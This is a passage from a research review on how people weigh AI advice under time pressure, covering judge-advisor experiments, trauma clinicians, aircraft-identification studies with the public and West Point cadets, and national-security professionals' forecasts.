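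*From 911 to Hospital* (2026), a paper on AI for ambulance crews, draws a partly different lesson from earlier studies. It reports that people rely more on AI suggestions when they have had little time to look at a case themselves, but are less likely to follow a suggestion blindly when they have enough time after receiving it. Both accounts could be right, because extra time might lead people to accept more good advice and reject more bad advice. The overall rate of following advice would then rise or fall depending on how often the system was right. These rates are therefore hard to compare between experiments unless researchers report them separately for right and wrong advice.

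Taking advice can use up time as well as save it. In Cingl's experiment, participants earned a bonus that shrank by the second. Under the tightest limit it fell by 5 points a second, so participants who spent 20 seconds looking at other people's answers lost 100 points, as much as they could earn for an exact count. The time participants spent looking at others' counts was the best predictor of whether they changed their own. Cingl's explanation is that settling on a new number takes time. Some participants also said they avoided looking for fear of distraction.

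Using the advice took the pathologists much less time, because the AI system's estimate was a single number on the screen that they only had to type in. With a language model, an official can follow the recommendation at the top faster than working out an answer, but reading several pages of argument and checking the sources may take longer than a short deadline allows. Time pressure might therefore lead some officials to skip the advice and others to adopt the recommendation without reading the argument. The average weight on advice could then stay the same while both groups made worse decisions.

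Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues (2023), in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, found evidence that time pressure changed which kinds of AI assistance worked best on logic puzzles. The order of the rounds may also matter when the same people work with and without a time limit, because habits from the timed rounds could carry over to the untimed ones. Rosbach and colleagues reduced this risk by varying which condition came first. Voorter put the untimed rounds first for everyone, which avoids this carry-over but makes the effect of the timer hard to separate from that of practice.

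An experiment that adds a deadline and a reward together also cannot show which of them changed people's behaviour. Cingl paid for speed as well as accuracy, so participants had a reason to hurry even when the time limit didn't require it. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) compared bonuses for right answers, deductions for wrong ones, and bonuses for right answers within a time limit. Depending on the conditions, pressure could improve or worsen how well people chose when to follow the AI system.

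Losing time can change a yes-or-no decision much more abruptly than an estimate. Suppose an official would be right 75% of the time with a day to think and 60% with an hour, and an AI system is right 70% of the time. If their errors are independent and neither indicates which answers are doubtful, the official should always keep their own answer when they disagree with the system and have a day, and always switch when they have an hour. If they were estimating a quantity, the weight they should give the system's advice would rise gradually as time got shorter. A large jump in switching under a deadline could therefore be sensible, and no jump could be a mistake. To tell which, an experimenter has to know how accurate people are without advice under each time limit. Rosbach and colleagues measured this, which is one reason their small experiment is more informative than its size suggests.

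## Advice before or after one's own judgment

In the standard judge-advisor experiment, the judge has to give an estimate before seeing any advice. No such rule applies to an official with an hour to answer a hard question, who may go straight to an AI system and start from its answer, much as the pathologists could when they judged each image for the second time.

Whether advice comes before or after an official's own judgment matters because an official who hasn't formed a view has no estimate to favour over the advice. Researchers also need a first estimate to calculate the weight of advice.

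Experimenters who show advice first often count how many people agree with it. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out that this doesn't separate people who relied on the system from people who would have given the same answer anyway. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) argues that decisions made with AI have to be compared with decisions the AI has not influenced. Only some of the experiments below allow that comparison.

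### Keeping people from forming an opinion

In *Exploiting the Wisdom of Others to Make Better Decisions*, Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel (2011) found that people with no opinion of their own used advice well. In their first study, 67 students estimated the calories in 20 foods, such as a bowl of cooked rice, and earned a shekel (about 25 cents) for each estimate within 15% of the right answer. The "full-view" group gave an estimate, saw five other people's estimates, and answered again. The "blindfold" group saw a letter instead of the food's name, and based their answers only on six other people's estimates. Those people had known what the food was, and the computer drew their estimates at random from a pool of 100.

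The full-view group missed by an average of 91 calories at first and 76 after seeing the advice. The blindfold group, whose members didn't know what food they were judging, missed by 66.

The difference came from how the two groups combined the estimates. Full-view participants kept their first answer 52.5% of the time. Their final answers were on average 27 calories from their own first estimate and 96 to 106 from each adviser's. Blindfolded participants' answers were about equally far (84 to 91 calories) from all six estimates. A plain average of the six would have missed by only 55 calories, so both groups wasted information, the full-view group more so. Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel calculated that the average of just two randomly chosen estimates would have missed by 74, slightly less than full-view participants did with six.

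A second study, with 89 participants, tested whether the full-view group's larger errors came from having to state a first estimate. The full-view group saw the food's name and six estimates together, and answered once. They again missed by 76 calories, compared with 66 for the blindfold group. Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel infer that people who know the question form a private estimate without being asked, then favour advisers whose estimates are close to it. An experienced official may therefore discount an AI system's answer even when reading it first, because the official already had a view of the question.

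In the third study, 46 blindfolded participants learned the food's name after answering and could then revise their calorie estimates. They changed their estimates about 80% of the time, but were about as accurate as before (off by 66 calories, against 64) and still more accurate than the full-view group, who were off by 78. Learning the name raised their confidence from 44% to 60%. In all three studies, the blindfolded participants answered more accurately than the full-view ones but with less confidence.

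This supports delaying one's own judgment. Because the blindfolded participants depended completely on their advisers, their errors were 13 to 18% smaller. An official who has assessments from several equally competent analysts, and who knows no more than they do, might well do better to combine them before forming an opinion. A milder version doesn't require hiding anything. In *When Guessing What Another Person Would Say Is Better*, people gave their own opinion, saw others' opinions, and then answered as they thought another judge would. They weighted the opinions more equally and were more accurate than people who answered for themselves.

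The case for leaving out one's own estimate is much weaker when there is only one adviser. In the calorie task, the judge's own guess was one of six similar guesses, so leaving it out reduced accuracy only slightly. If six people's errors are independent and equally large, the average of five estimates has a typical error only about 10% larger than the average of all six. With a single adviser, a person who has no opinion can only adopt the advice. If judge and adviser make independent errors, giving the advice a weight of only 0.3 is still more accurate than adopting it outright, unless the adviser's typical error is less than about 73% of the judge's. Five AI agents that run on the same model may be little better than one adviser.

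Blindfolded participants also couldn't tell whether an estimate was absurd for the food in question. One bad guess among six did limited damage, but an official who relies on one AI system needs some view of the question to notice an absurd answer. Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel say that blindfolding is hard to apply outside the laboratory, and that suspending judgment matters less when the decision maker knows more than the advisers.

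### An AI answer on the screen from the start

*Deciding Fast and Slow* (Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) studied the order of advice and judgment that a hurried official is likely to use. Participants saw the AI system's answer along with the case, and the experiment tested how far they would move away from it. Later work sometimes groups this paper with experiments on revising a first answer, but its participants never gave one.

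In the first experiment, 47 online workers predicted whether students would pass or fail a class, using details such as absences and past failures. They practised on 15 students, with feedback, and the researchers told them that the AI system was 85% accurate. They then judged 36 more students, with 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds for each. For eight of these students, the researchers had secretly reversed a correct AI prediction to give participants a chance to do better than the system.

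Participants rejected the reversed predictions 48% of the time when they had 10 seconds and 67% of the time when they had 25. This upward trend was statistically significant, but its size is uncertain. The 95% confidence interval corresponds to a rise of 2 to 27 percentage points over that range. For the other students, participants rejected the system's prediction only about 10% of the time, however long they had.

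Rastogi and colleagues explain the result by anchoring, in which people start from the first answer they see and stop adjusting too early, especially when they are short of time. But the experiment had no group without AI, so some participants given 10 seconds may have misjudged the student on their own.

Their second experiment, with 479 people, included a group that worked without the AI system. In cases where the system was wrong and its confidence was low, people who worked alone for 25 seconds were right 61.8% of the time, compared with 37.5% for people who had the same 25 seconds but saw the system's answer. People who saw the answer and had 18 seconds on every case were right 36.4% of the time, so the extra time made very little difference. Telling people that the system's confidence was low, and giving them 25 seconds for that reason, raised the figure to 43.8%, still far below that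 of people working alone.

Overall accuracy was about the same for everyone: people alone were right 61.9% of the time, the system 60%, and the groups with AI help 61 to 62%. Seeing the system's answer first made people less accurate where it was wrong and more accurate where it was right, and the two effects cancelled out. For an official, the second experiment is more worrying than the first. The first suggests that a little more time protects people from a wrong answer, but in the second, people often accepted wrong answers they knew enough to reject, even though they had as much time as people working alone.

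Extra time for the final decision had the opposite effect in the work of Cao and colleagues, whose participants answered before seeing the advice. It moved them towards the AI system's answer rather than away from it. Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, suggest that both results may come from anchoring, in which people short of time stay near whichever answer came first. The same deadline could therefore make an official discount an AI system if the official answered first, or depend on it if the system did.

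### The same advice, before or after a first decision

Swaroop and colleagues tested both orders in one experiment. Participants played doctors who prescribe medicine to sick aliens, using a list of symptoms and a set of rules. Some saw an AI recommendation and a short explanation alongside the puzzle, while others first chose a medicine, then saw the recommendation and could change their minds. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, an effective but second-best one 20% of the time, and a wrong one 20% of the time. The best medicine scored 1 and the second-best 0.5.

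In the main experiment, 316 people each worked for 20 minutes. Half saw a clock for the whole session and a 60-second countdown on each puzzle that turned red at zero. They could go over the 60 seconds, but Swaroop and colleagues describe the time pressure as fairly strong.

| When people saw the recommendation | Timers | Average score | Seconds per puzzle | Followed wrong or second-best advice |
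|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | No | 0.66 | 86 | – |
| Never | Yes | 0.51 | 44 | – |
| With the puzzle | No | 0.77 | 76 | 41% |
| With the puzzle | Yes | 0.74 | 41 | 59% |
| After a first decision | No | 0.79 | 79 | 36% |
| After a first decision | Yes | 0.76 | 55 | 44% |

Without timers, it made no reliable difference whether people saw the recommendation before or after making their own decision. With timers, people who saw it at once followed 59% of the bad advice, compared with 44% for people who decided first, and took 14 seconds less per puzzle. The two groups scored about the same.

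The 59% is less alarming than it looks because it includes second-best medicines, which some people would have chosen without any advice. Swaroop and colleagues don't report how often people without AI picked the same medicine. People without AI also performed much worse under the timers, so it was reasonable to rely more on a system whose average score was 0.70.

The evidence is also less consistent than the table suggests. In an earlier experiment, 159 people alternated between five-minute shifts with and without a timer, and the timer did not reliably increase how often they followed bad advice shown with the puzzle. Swaroop and colleagues think this is because people who had worked with a timer kept working the same way without one. If officials do that too, they could keep starting from the AI system's answer after the emergency ends.

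Whether an extra 14 seconds per decision matters depends on how many decisions there are. In a 20-minute shift, someone who saw the advice at once could finish about 29 puzzles and someone who decided first about 22, so at nearly equal accuracy the person who saw the advice at once would help more patients. An official sorting hundreds of incoming reports is in a similar position, but one with a single decision to make can usually accept a short delay. A first judgment on a foreign-policy question could take much longer than one on a puzzle, though, and nearly all of that time goes into making the judgment rather than writing it down.

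Deciding first helped some people more than others. In an exploratory analysis, Swaroop and colleagues split participants into those who followed bad advice more often and those who followed it less. On hard puzzles under time pressure, those who followed it more often scored 55% when the recommendation came with the puzzle and 70% when it came after their own decision. The others did about equally well either way, and worked faster when the advice came first. People's habits were fairly stable during the session, but personality questionnaires did not reliably predict them, so an organisation would have to watch how its officials use a system to know who needs to decide before seeing its advice.

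### Trauma doctors with two minutes

Mastrianni and colleagues tested people with relevant expertise, unlike the online puzzle-solvers. The participants were 35 surgeons, emergency physicians and other clinicians from six American hospital systems, all trained in treating severe injuries. Each listened to 12 cases based on real injured children and decided whether the child needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. The recordings lasted about a minute and a half, and participants had 30 more seconds to finish answering.

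Participants had no AI support for some cases. For others, a display listed the findings as the narrator reported them and marked the abnormal ones. For a third set, the display also gave a risk estimate and a recommendation when the recording ended. The researchers simulated the system and made a quarter of its recommendations wrong.

Participants with both information and recommendations had 1.8 times the odds of a correct decision compared with no support (95% confidence interval 1.2 to 2.7). They were right roughly two-thirds of the time, rather than a little over half. Information alone gave 1.26 times the odds, a difference that could be due to chance. The direct comparison between the two displays was not significant either, so the results don't show that recommendations are better than information. Neither kind of support changed how long people took.

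It is also unclear how much of the gain came from the recommendations. When participants settled on an answer before the recording ended, and so before any recommendation appeared, they were right 64% of the time in the recommendation condition and 55% with information alone, even though the two displays worked the same way up to that point. Some of this gap may arise because the 64% figure leaves out people who changed their minds later, but some of the apparent benefit may be due to chance.

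Most participants had made up their minds before the system gave its view, though nobody had asked them to. The counts of what happened next are small, but they show what a first judgment does to advice:

- When a correct recommendation appeared and the participant's answer was wrong, the participant corrected it in 15 cases and kept it in 51.
- When a wrong recommendation appeared and the participant's answer was right, the participant kept it in 29 cases and gave it up in 2.
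- When a wrong recommendation appeared and the participant had not answered yet, 6 of 12 answers were wrong.

Once these clinicians had given a first answer, they rarely followed bad advice, and they were only slightly more likely to follow good advice. The undecided participants may have faced harder cases, so the last figure doesn't prove that being undecided made them easier to mislead.

Eighteen clinicians said they had considered the recommendations, and one emergency physician valued even the wrong ones as a reason to stop and think. Twelve ignored the recommendations. Several clinicians worried about the legal consequences of overruling the system, and a junior surgeon said that in real life it might be frightening to go against it. Officials could have the same fear if there were a written record of their disagreeing with an AI system.

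Timing was also a problem for the system. A recommendation made early in an emergency can still change what the team does, but it rests on little information. A later one is more likely to be right but comes after the team has committed to a course of action. An AI system advising during an attack would face the same problem.

### Recording a judgment first

The obvious safeguard is to have officials write down their own answer before they see the AI system's. There is fairly good evidence that this makes people less likely to follow wrong advice. It did so under time pressure in the alien puzzles, and the trauma clinicians rarely gave up a right answer for a wrong recommendation. But people also reject good advice. Mastrianni and colleagues note that in earlier experiments with this kind of safeguard, people accepted fewer recommendations, whether or not they were correct, and thought the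 systems less useful.

Suppose the question is yes or no, and that recording a judgment first makes people 15 percentage points less likely to follow wrong advice, as in the puzzles. If it also makes them 5 points less likely to follow right advice, it improves decisions only when the system is right less than 75% of the time. If both drops are 15 points, it helps only when the system is right less than half the time. Recording a judgment first is therefore most useful on unfamiliar questions, where a system is most likely to fail, and may do harm on routine ones that the system handles well.

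Very short deadlines may also count against forming one's own judgment first. Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026), in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, gave 393 people a set of conflicting documents about a civic decision and asked them to write an essay justifying their choice. This task is closer to an official's work than puzzles are. Participants had 10 or 30 minutes and could use a chatbot for the first third of that time, the last third, all of it or none.

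With 30 minutes, participants who began by working alone wrote better essays and remembered the documents better than those who had the chatbot from the start. With 10 minutes, those who had the chatbot from the start wrote better essays. The essay scores mainly reflect how many sound arguments participants drew from the documents, so they don't show whether a wrong answer misled anyone. But the results suggest that an official with too little time to read the evidence gains little by working through it alone first. Participants' ratings of their own thinking hardly differed between conditions, so an official would probably not notice which order was working better.

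In medicine, the order of advice and judgment may matter less than whether help is available. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised trial by Everett and colleagues in which clinicians made better diagnoses with AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave its opinion before or after they gave theirs.

The safeguard also requires time to weigh the advice after it arrives. If officials spend the whole hour on their own judgment and see the AI system's answer in the last minute, Cao and colleagues' results suggest that they will mostly keep their original judgment. A short first judgment, with a note of how sure the official is, would leave more time for the advice. For questions that officials can foresee, it would be better still to write that judgment before the crisis.

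Officials should probably not show the AI system the record of their own judgment before it answers. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) warns that a clinician's view can steer a system toward either kind of recommendation. If the same holds for officials, an official who enters a mistaken view may get it back as advice and take the agreement as confirmation. In one workflow the paper describes, the system analyses the case by itself before asking the clinician for an assessment.

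Recording the official's first answer would be useful even where it didn't improve the decision. With that answer, the system's answer and the final decision on file, a government could later count how often its officials had given up a right answer for a wrong one, and how often they had rejected a right answer from the system. Without the first answer, it could count only how often the final decision matched the system's answer.

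## Identifying aircraft in ten seconds

A government that recorded its officials' first answers could measure both automation bias, which is following a machine's recommendation when it is wrong, and algorithm aversion, which is rejecting the recommendation when it is right. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) recorded first answers in a military task that gave people seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. Cadets at the United States Military Academy at West Point did the same task in a later experiment.

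Both mistakes have contributed to deaths in air defence. In 1988, the crew of the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. In 2003, American Patriot missile units fired on friendly aircraft in two accidents that killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn blame the accidents partly on an error in an automated aid and an established practice of leaving the system on its automatic settings.

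### The friend-or-foe task

The first experiment took place in 2022, with about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries: Australia, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden, the United Kingdom and the United States. The samples were nationally representative except in Russia and China, where they covered only urban adults. Participants saw a picture of an aircraft and decided whether it belonged to their own country's military or to an adversary's. They could tell the two apart by the taper of the wings, the shape of the wing tips and the shape of the tail.

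Participants began with five practice rounds, with no time limit and nothing hidden, and learned after each one whether they were right. Ten real rounds followed. In the first five, they had 10 seconds and could only partly see the features. In the last five, they had 7 seconds and one feature was completely hidden.

After answering, participants usually received a recommendation from a "team member", either a human analyst or an AI algorithm, and could keep their answer or switch. In about one in nine rounds, the team could not reach them, and their first answer stood. The time limit applied to the first identification, and Horowitz and Kahn do not mention a limit on the decision to switch.

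The adviser's label also varied. Some advisers were described as having undergone "extensive testing and training" on the task, and others as "still undergoing testing". In every round, the computer randomly chose the kind of adviser, the label, and whether the advice was right. Four of the eight versions of the advice were right, so the advice was no better than a coin toss, whatever the label. Participants didn't know this, and those who believed that the adviser had passed extensive tests had good reason to switch. A high switching rate is therefore not by itself a sign of poor judgment.

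### When people switched

Participants changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. Because right and wrong advice were equally common, the adviser disagreed with the participant in about half of those rounds. Participants therefore gave up their answer in at most about 46% of disagreements, which is within the range of 33 to 54% that Tsuchiya and Baba found for a single AI adviser.

The table shows the estimated effect of three things on the switching rate, in percentage points.

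| Change | AI adviser | Human adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Harder round instead of easier round | +3.5 | +4.1 |
| Adviser "extensively tested" instead of "still undergoing testing" | +1.7 | +1.6 |
| One more practice round right | −1.1 | −0.8 |

People took more advice on the harder rounds, as they might in a crisis, but the increase was small and its cause is unclear. The harder rounds allowed three seconds less, hid more of the aircraft and always came last. Participants may have switched more because they had less time, because they could see less, or because by the sixth round they were bored or had grown used to taking advice. Everyone who received advice had a time limit, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of time pressure. Horowitz and Kahn did not set out to measure it, because they regarded the effects of difficulty and time constraints as firmly established, but direct tests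 of time pressure have had mixed results.

Most participants could hardly do the task even without a time limit. On average, they got 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, compared with the 2.5 expected from guessing. Their scores had a standard deviation of 1.21, close to the 1.12 expected if everybody had guessed. A rough calculation from these figures suggests that luck accounts for about four-fifths of the variation in practice scores.

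Yet people's scores affected how much advice they took. With an AI adviser, those who got every practice round wrong switched over 25% of the time, compared with 18% for those with perfect scores. Horowitz and Kahn use the practice score as a measure of self-confidence, and the result fits Wang and Du's finding that less confident judges take more advice. If the scores were mostly luck, though, the feedback made some people more confident without their being much better at the task. An official whose last few judgments turned out well by luck might likewise be too quick to discount an AI system's advice.

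When the label was all participants knew about the adviser, it made less difference than might be expected. It mattered mainly to people who trusted AI more than average and to those who had done well in practice. People with perfect practice scores switched for about 20% of recommendations from a tested AI system and 16% from an untested one, while people with low scores treated the two alike. Participants switched most often for the well-tested human analyst, about 24% of the time regardless of practice score, so this experiment shows no general preference for machines.

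### Knowing a little about AI

Horowitz and Kahn's main hypothesis was that people who know nothing about AI avoid it, people who know a little rely on it too much, and people who know a lot rely on it about as much as they should. They scored each participant's AI background from 0 to 1, based on two quiz questions, general familiarity, and experience with programming and AI applications. Only 25 of about 9,000 people got both quiz questions right.

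In the study's statistical model, the chance of switching after AI advice is 20% at the lowest background score, rises to 25% at a score of about 0.42, and falls to 16% at the highest. The evidence for the fall is weaker than the evidence for the rise. The published coefficients imply that the 16% applies to a score of 1, but nobody scored above about 0.9, where the model gives roughly 19%. Three-quarters of participants scored below about 0.31, so the decline depends on a small minority.

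A switching rate also counts good and bad switches together. One result separates them for people who had done badly in practice. When these people switched to an AI system's answer, they were right about half the time if they had little AI background and nearly 70% of the time if they had a lot. If that result holds up, knowledge of AI helped people choose which advice to follow, although presumably few people had both a poor practice score and a strong AI background.

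### West Point cadets

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to West Point cadets, who will become army officers. The director of a compulsory course in international relations emailed 529 cadets and offered a small course bonus, and 236 completed the survey. The researchers compared them with the 702 people in the 2022 data who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

Kahn and colleagues measured automation bias and algorithm aversion only in the five easier rounds, because participants in the harder ones could not always check the advice against the picture. Cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9.0% for the public. They rejected correct AI advice about as often as the public did, in 44.4% of trials compared with 45.1%. Kahn and colleagues conclude that cadets are less prone to automation bias but no less prone to algorithm aversion.

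These percentages are hard to interpret because each appears to be a share of all the easier rounds with AI advice, whether the advice was right or wrong. There were 1,592 such rounds for the public and 516 for the cadets, close to what the design would produce. For the public, 702 people playing five rounds each, with an AI adviser in four-ninths of them, makes 1,560. People can follow wrong advice only in rounds where the advice is wrong, so the first pair of figures should be roughly doubled, to 8% and 18%. A regression in the same paper, restricted to rounds with wrong advice, gives 8.3% and 18.2%.

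Doubling the second pair implausibly implies that both groups rejected about nine-tenths of the right advice. The count seems to include people who had already given the right answer and so had no reason to switch. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that people may keep an answer because they are confident in it rather than because they distrust the system, but people who already agreed with the system did not reject its advice.

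The table shows how much the choice of denominator matters. The first and fourth rows give the published figures. The second and fifth rows assume that half of the advice was right. The third and sixth also assume that first answers were right as often as in practice, 77% of the time for cadets and 52% for the public.

| Measure | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong advice, share of all rounds with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
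| Followed wrong advice, share of rounds with wrong advice | about 8% | about 18% |
| Followed wrong advice after a right first answer | about 10% | about 35% |
| Did not switch to right advice, share of all rounds with AI advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |
| Did not switch to right advice, share of rounds with right advice | about 89% | about 90% |
| Did not switch to right advice after a wrong first answer | about 50% | about 80% |

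On these assumptions, cadets gave up fewer right answers than the public and corrected more of their wrong ones, though the published aversion rates obscure the second difference. The estimates are fragile because timed rounds with partly hidden aircraft may not match practice. If the public's first answers were right 65% of the time, its figures would be about 28% and 72%. The cadets' 50% comes from only about 60 rounds and could easily be 30% or 65%. Their lower rate of following wrong advice is better supported, but it too comes from only 20 cases.

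The overall switching rates have a similar problem. The paper's tables show the public switching in 23% of rounds with advice and the cadets in 14%, but its text gives 11.6% and 6.5%. Kahn and colleagues do not explain the difference. Cadets switched about 40% less often than the public in both sets of figures, but the absolute rates are uncertain.

The cadets also switched more often when the adviser was labelled well tested (8.5% of rounds) than when it was labelled as still being tested (4.6%), while the comparison group switched at nearly the same rate for both (11.7% and 11.4%). These figures use the lower scale in the paper's text, and on the scale in its tables the cadets' rates would be nearer 18% and 10%. Whether the adviser was an AI system or a human made almost no difference to the cadets.

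Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign that cadets match their confidence to a system's proven reliability. That was sensible given what the cadets had been told, but in this experiment the well-tested advisers were wrong as often as the others. Modern War Institute's *Trust but Verify* reports that American service members also say their trust in AI-enhanced weapons depends on technical specifications, perceived effectiveness and regulation. In a crisis, they would usually have to rely on what others told them about all three.

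### Did training make the difference?

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and exposure to AI may explain the cadets' results. All cadets learn the basics of working with AI, and West Point's theme for the 2024–25 academic year was "The Human and the Machine". *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) also lists training among the remedies for automation bias, along with better design and better procedures. Defense One's headline, *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026), goes further than the evidence, because the study compared cadets with the public and did not train anybody. The cadets had chosen a military academy and been admitted to it, so they may have differed from the public before their first lesson, and nobody tested them on arrival.

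The most obvious difference is that cadets were much better at the task. Someone who recognizes the tail of a friendly aircraft has a reason to ignore an adviser who calls it hostile, unlike someone who is guessing. Skill may also explain why cadets paid attention to the label, since people with the best practice scores in the nine-country sample also distinguished between tested and untested AI systems, without any military training.

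In Kahn and colleagues' paper, cadets were still less likely to follow wrong advice after the regression controlled for practice scores, AI background, attitudes to AI, age and sex. This is only weak evidence against the skill explanation, because five practice rounds measure skill so crudely that adjusting for them removes only part of its effect.

In the same regression, people with a stronger AI background were no less likely to follow wrong advice than people with a weaker one, which gives little support to the idea that knowing about AI protected the cadets. Kahn and colleagues argue that cadets have moved further from over-reliance toward good judgment, but the cadets' average background score was 0.41, almost exactly the score at which reliance peaks in the 2022 model. This comparison is rough because the two studies weight the parts of the score differently.

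The three years between the surveys also complicate the comparison. The public answered in 2022 and the cadets in May 2025, by which time many people were familiar with chatbots. Kahn and colleagues argue that the average person's knowledge changed little, though they concede that the later date must explain some of the cadets' greater familiarity with AI. The cadets were also Americans answering a request from their own course director, while the public came from nine countries and may have taken the survey less seriously. A participant who clicked at random would get about half of the practice rounds right and switch answers half the time, which would look like automation bias.

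Among the public, people who thought AI was more accurate than humans outnumbered those who disagreed by 27 percentage points, while among cadets those who disagreed were ahead by 7. Cadets were also more likely to see AI as dangerous and to find it exciting. Their doubts about its accuracy could explain why they switched less, and could have come from their courses or from using chatbots that made mistakes.

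A proper test of training would randomly assign some cadets to a course and give everyone the task before and after it. It would also have to test lessons about AI separately from lessons in recognising aircraft. Officials can take a course on the weaknesses of AI systems in a few days, but learning to judge a rival government's intentions takes years. If the cadets' advantage came mainly from being good at the task, a short course on AI might achieve little.

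Experience with a task doesn't always protect people either. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* describes a 1998 study by Mosier and colleagues in which experienced pilots were more prone than inexperienced ones to errors of omission, where they failed to act because the automated system had raised no alarm. The aircraft task could not detect these errors, because participants always answered first and could change their answers only when they received advice.

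The cadets are also very different from the officials who would manage a crisis. Their average age was under 23, and Horowitz and Kahn describe identifying aircraft as work for fairly low-ranking personnel rather than for people in the White House. Horowitz told Defense One that the cadets' training was "probably not representative of the average military right now". The lower rate of automation bias comes from the rounds with more time and a visible answer, not from those most like a crisis, so it is unknown whether cadets would resist wrong advice as well with 7 seconds and a feature missing.

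### Other experiments with military personnel

Kahn and colleagues call their results the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population, but Salatino and colleagues had already used a drone experiment to test how Belgian cadets and officers responded to wrong AI advice. Two other experiments with military participants found no automation bias.

*Black Box Warfare* (2026) tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel with a replica of an AI system for choosing targets, according to the abstract quoted in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Shereshevsky, who ran the study with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, reports in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) that participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the AI system. The difference was largest when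 a strike would do a lot of collateral damage, and it disappeared when participants received more detailed information.

Unlike the aircraft task, the Israeli study compares how often soldiers approved strikes depending on the source of the information. A lower approval rate is a mistake only if the strikes should have gone ahead. Soldiers could also show no bias towards the machine and still approve too many strikes from both sources. Even so, the result suggests that high stakes can make military personnel warier of AI and that an explanation can remove that wariness, though this is an improvement only if the recommendation is sound.

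Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, found that advice can have no detectable effect. They showed 81 trainee officers in Australia 12 video clips of about 20 seconds each. Participants controlled a remote weapon and had to decide whether to shoot a person who was approaching friendly soldiers and might be holding a rifle, a camera or a phone. Some clips carried labels, like those of object-recognition software, that correctly or incorrectly named what was on the screen. Neither the correct nor the incorrect labels made a detectable difference to participants' decisions. Dobos and colleagues think participants were confident enough in what they could see to decide without relying on the labels, but a sample of 81 could have missed a modest effect.

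Research outside the military also suggests that people who know a task are harder to mislead. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks (2025)* covers nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four that did not had experts do tasks from their own work. Three of the nine also did this, and they found much weaker bias. Many of the studies with stronger bias used online workers, who earn more by finishing quickly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026 (2026)* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people were less likely to correct an AI system's wrong suggestions when doing so took extra work. An official with ten minutes left might know enough to reject a wrong answer but not have time to work out a better one.

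The systems in the aircraft task were also unusually bad. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make more automation bias errors with an aid that is always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. A government that had used a reliable AI system for a year might therefore be more easily misled by the system's first serious error than cadets who had started using theirs ten minutes earlier.

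Organisations can also create dependence that no test of individuals would detect. Kahn and colleagues warn that standard procedures could instruct personnel to trust an AI system more than its accuracy warrants. They discuss Lavender, an AI system that Israel used in Gaza to recommend targets. Early reports suggested that operators had only seconds to decide on a strike, but Kahn and colleagues think these reports were probably wrong and that the system's use reflected the confidence levels commanders had agreed to accept. If so, the commanders had decided how much to rely on the system before any operator saw a target.

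## Security professionals in forecasts and simulated crises

The West Point cadets were still in training, while the officials who would manage a crisis have usually spent decades in their careers. Studies of people already working in national security are rarer, and only one of those below measured how far they moved towards advice. The professionals in that experiment gave very little weight to advice from either people or an algorithm. Other researchers have put professionals through simulated crises, in which an AI system with the authority to make decisions made them hesitate. Still others have surveyed professionals about how much they trust AI, but the trust people report in a survey can differ a good deal from how they act on a recommendation.

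### Forecasts by 70 professionals

In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) first tested members of the public using the standard judge-advisor design. Everyone doing the same task saw the same advice, but some read that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from other people. Both labels were accurate, because the advice was the average of earlier participants' answers, and averaging is a simple algorithm.

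| Task | Participants | Weight of "algorithm" advice | Weight of "human" advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of a person in a photograph | 202 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Next week's chart positions of ten songs | 215 | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| How much one stranger would like another | 286 | 0.38 | 0.26 |

Logg and colleagues asked 119 academic researchers to predict the result of the third experiment. On average, the researchers wrongly expected people to give the human advice 0.14 more weight.

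It also seems to conflict with the study by Önkal and colleagues, in which judges preferred a human expert to a statistical model. The results probably differ because Logg and colleagues compared the algorithm with ordinary participants, not experts. They acknowledge that people may prefer a human expert to either. An official choosing between an AI system and an experienced analyst is more like Önkal's judges.

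In a further experiment, 671 members of the public gave more weight to advice from an algorithm than to advice from a stranger, but underweighted the algorithm's advice much more. Those who read that the advice came from one randomly chosen person gave it a weight of 0.24, and those who read that an algorithm had based it on the estimates of 314 people gave it 0.34. The ideal weight is about 0.5 for a single equally able stranger and, if people's errors are independent, nearly 1 for the average of 314 people.

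For the experiment with professionals, a US government employee sent the survey to national-security email lists. Seventy people took part, most of them government staff or contractors. Sixty-seven were men, and the average age was 46. Logg and colleagues compared them with 301 online workers who answered the same four questions. One was the photograph task, and the other three asked for the probability of an event. The advice on these three came from a public forecasting tournament, and participants read that it was either an algorithm's estimate or the forecasters' average. More accurate forecasts earned more entries in a raffle, in which professionals could win an iPad and online workers could win $10.

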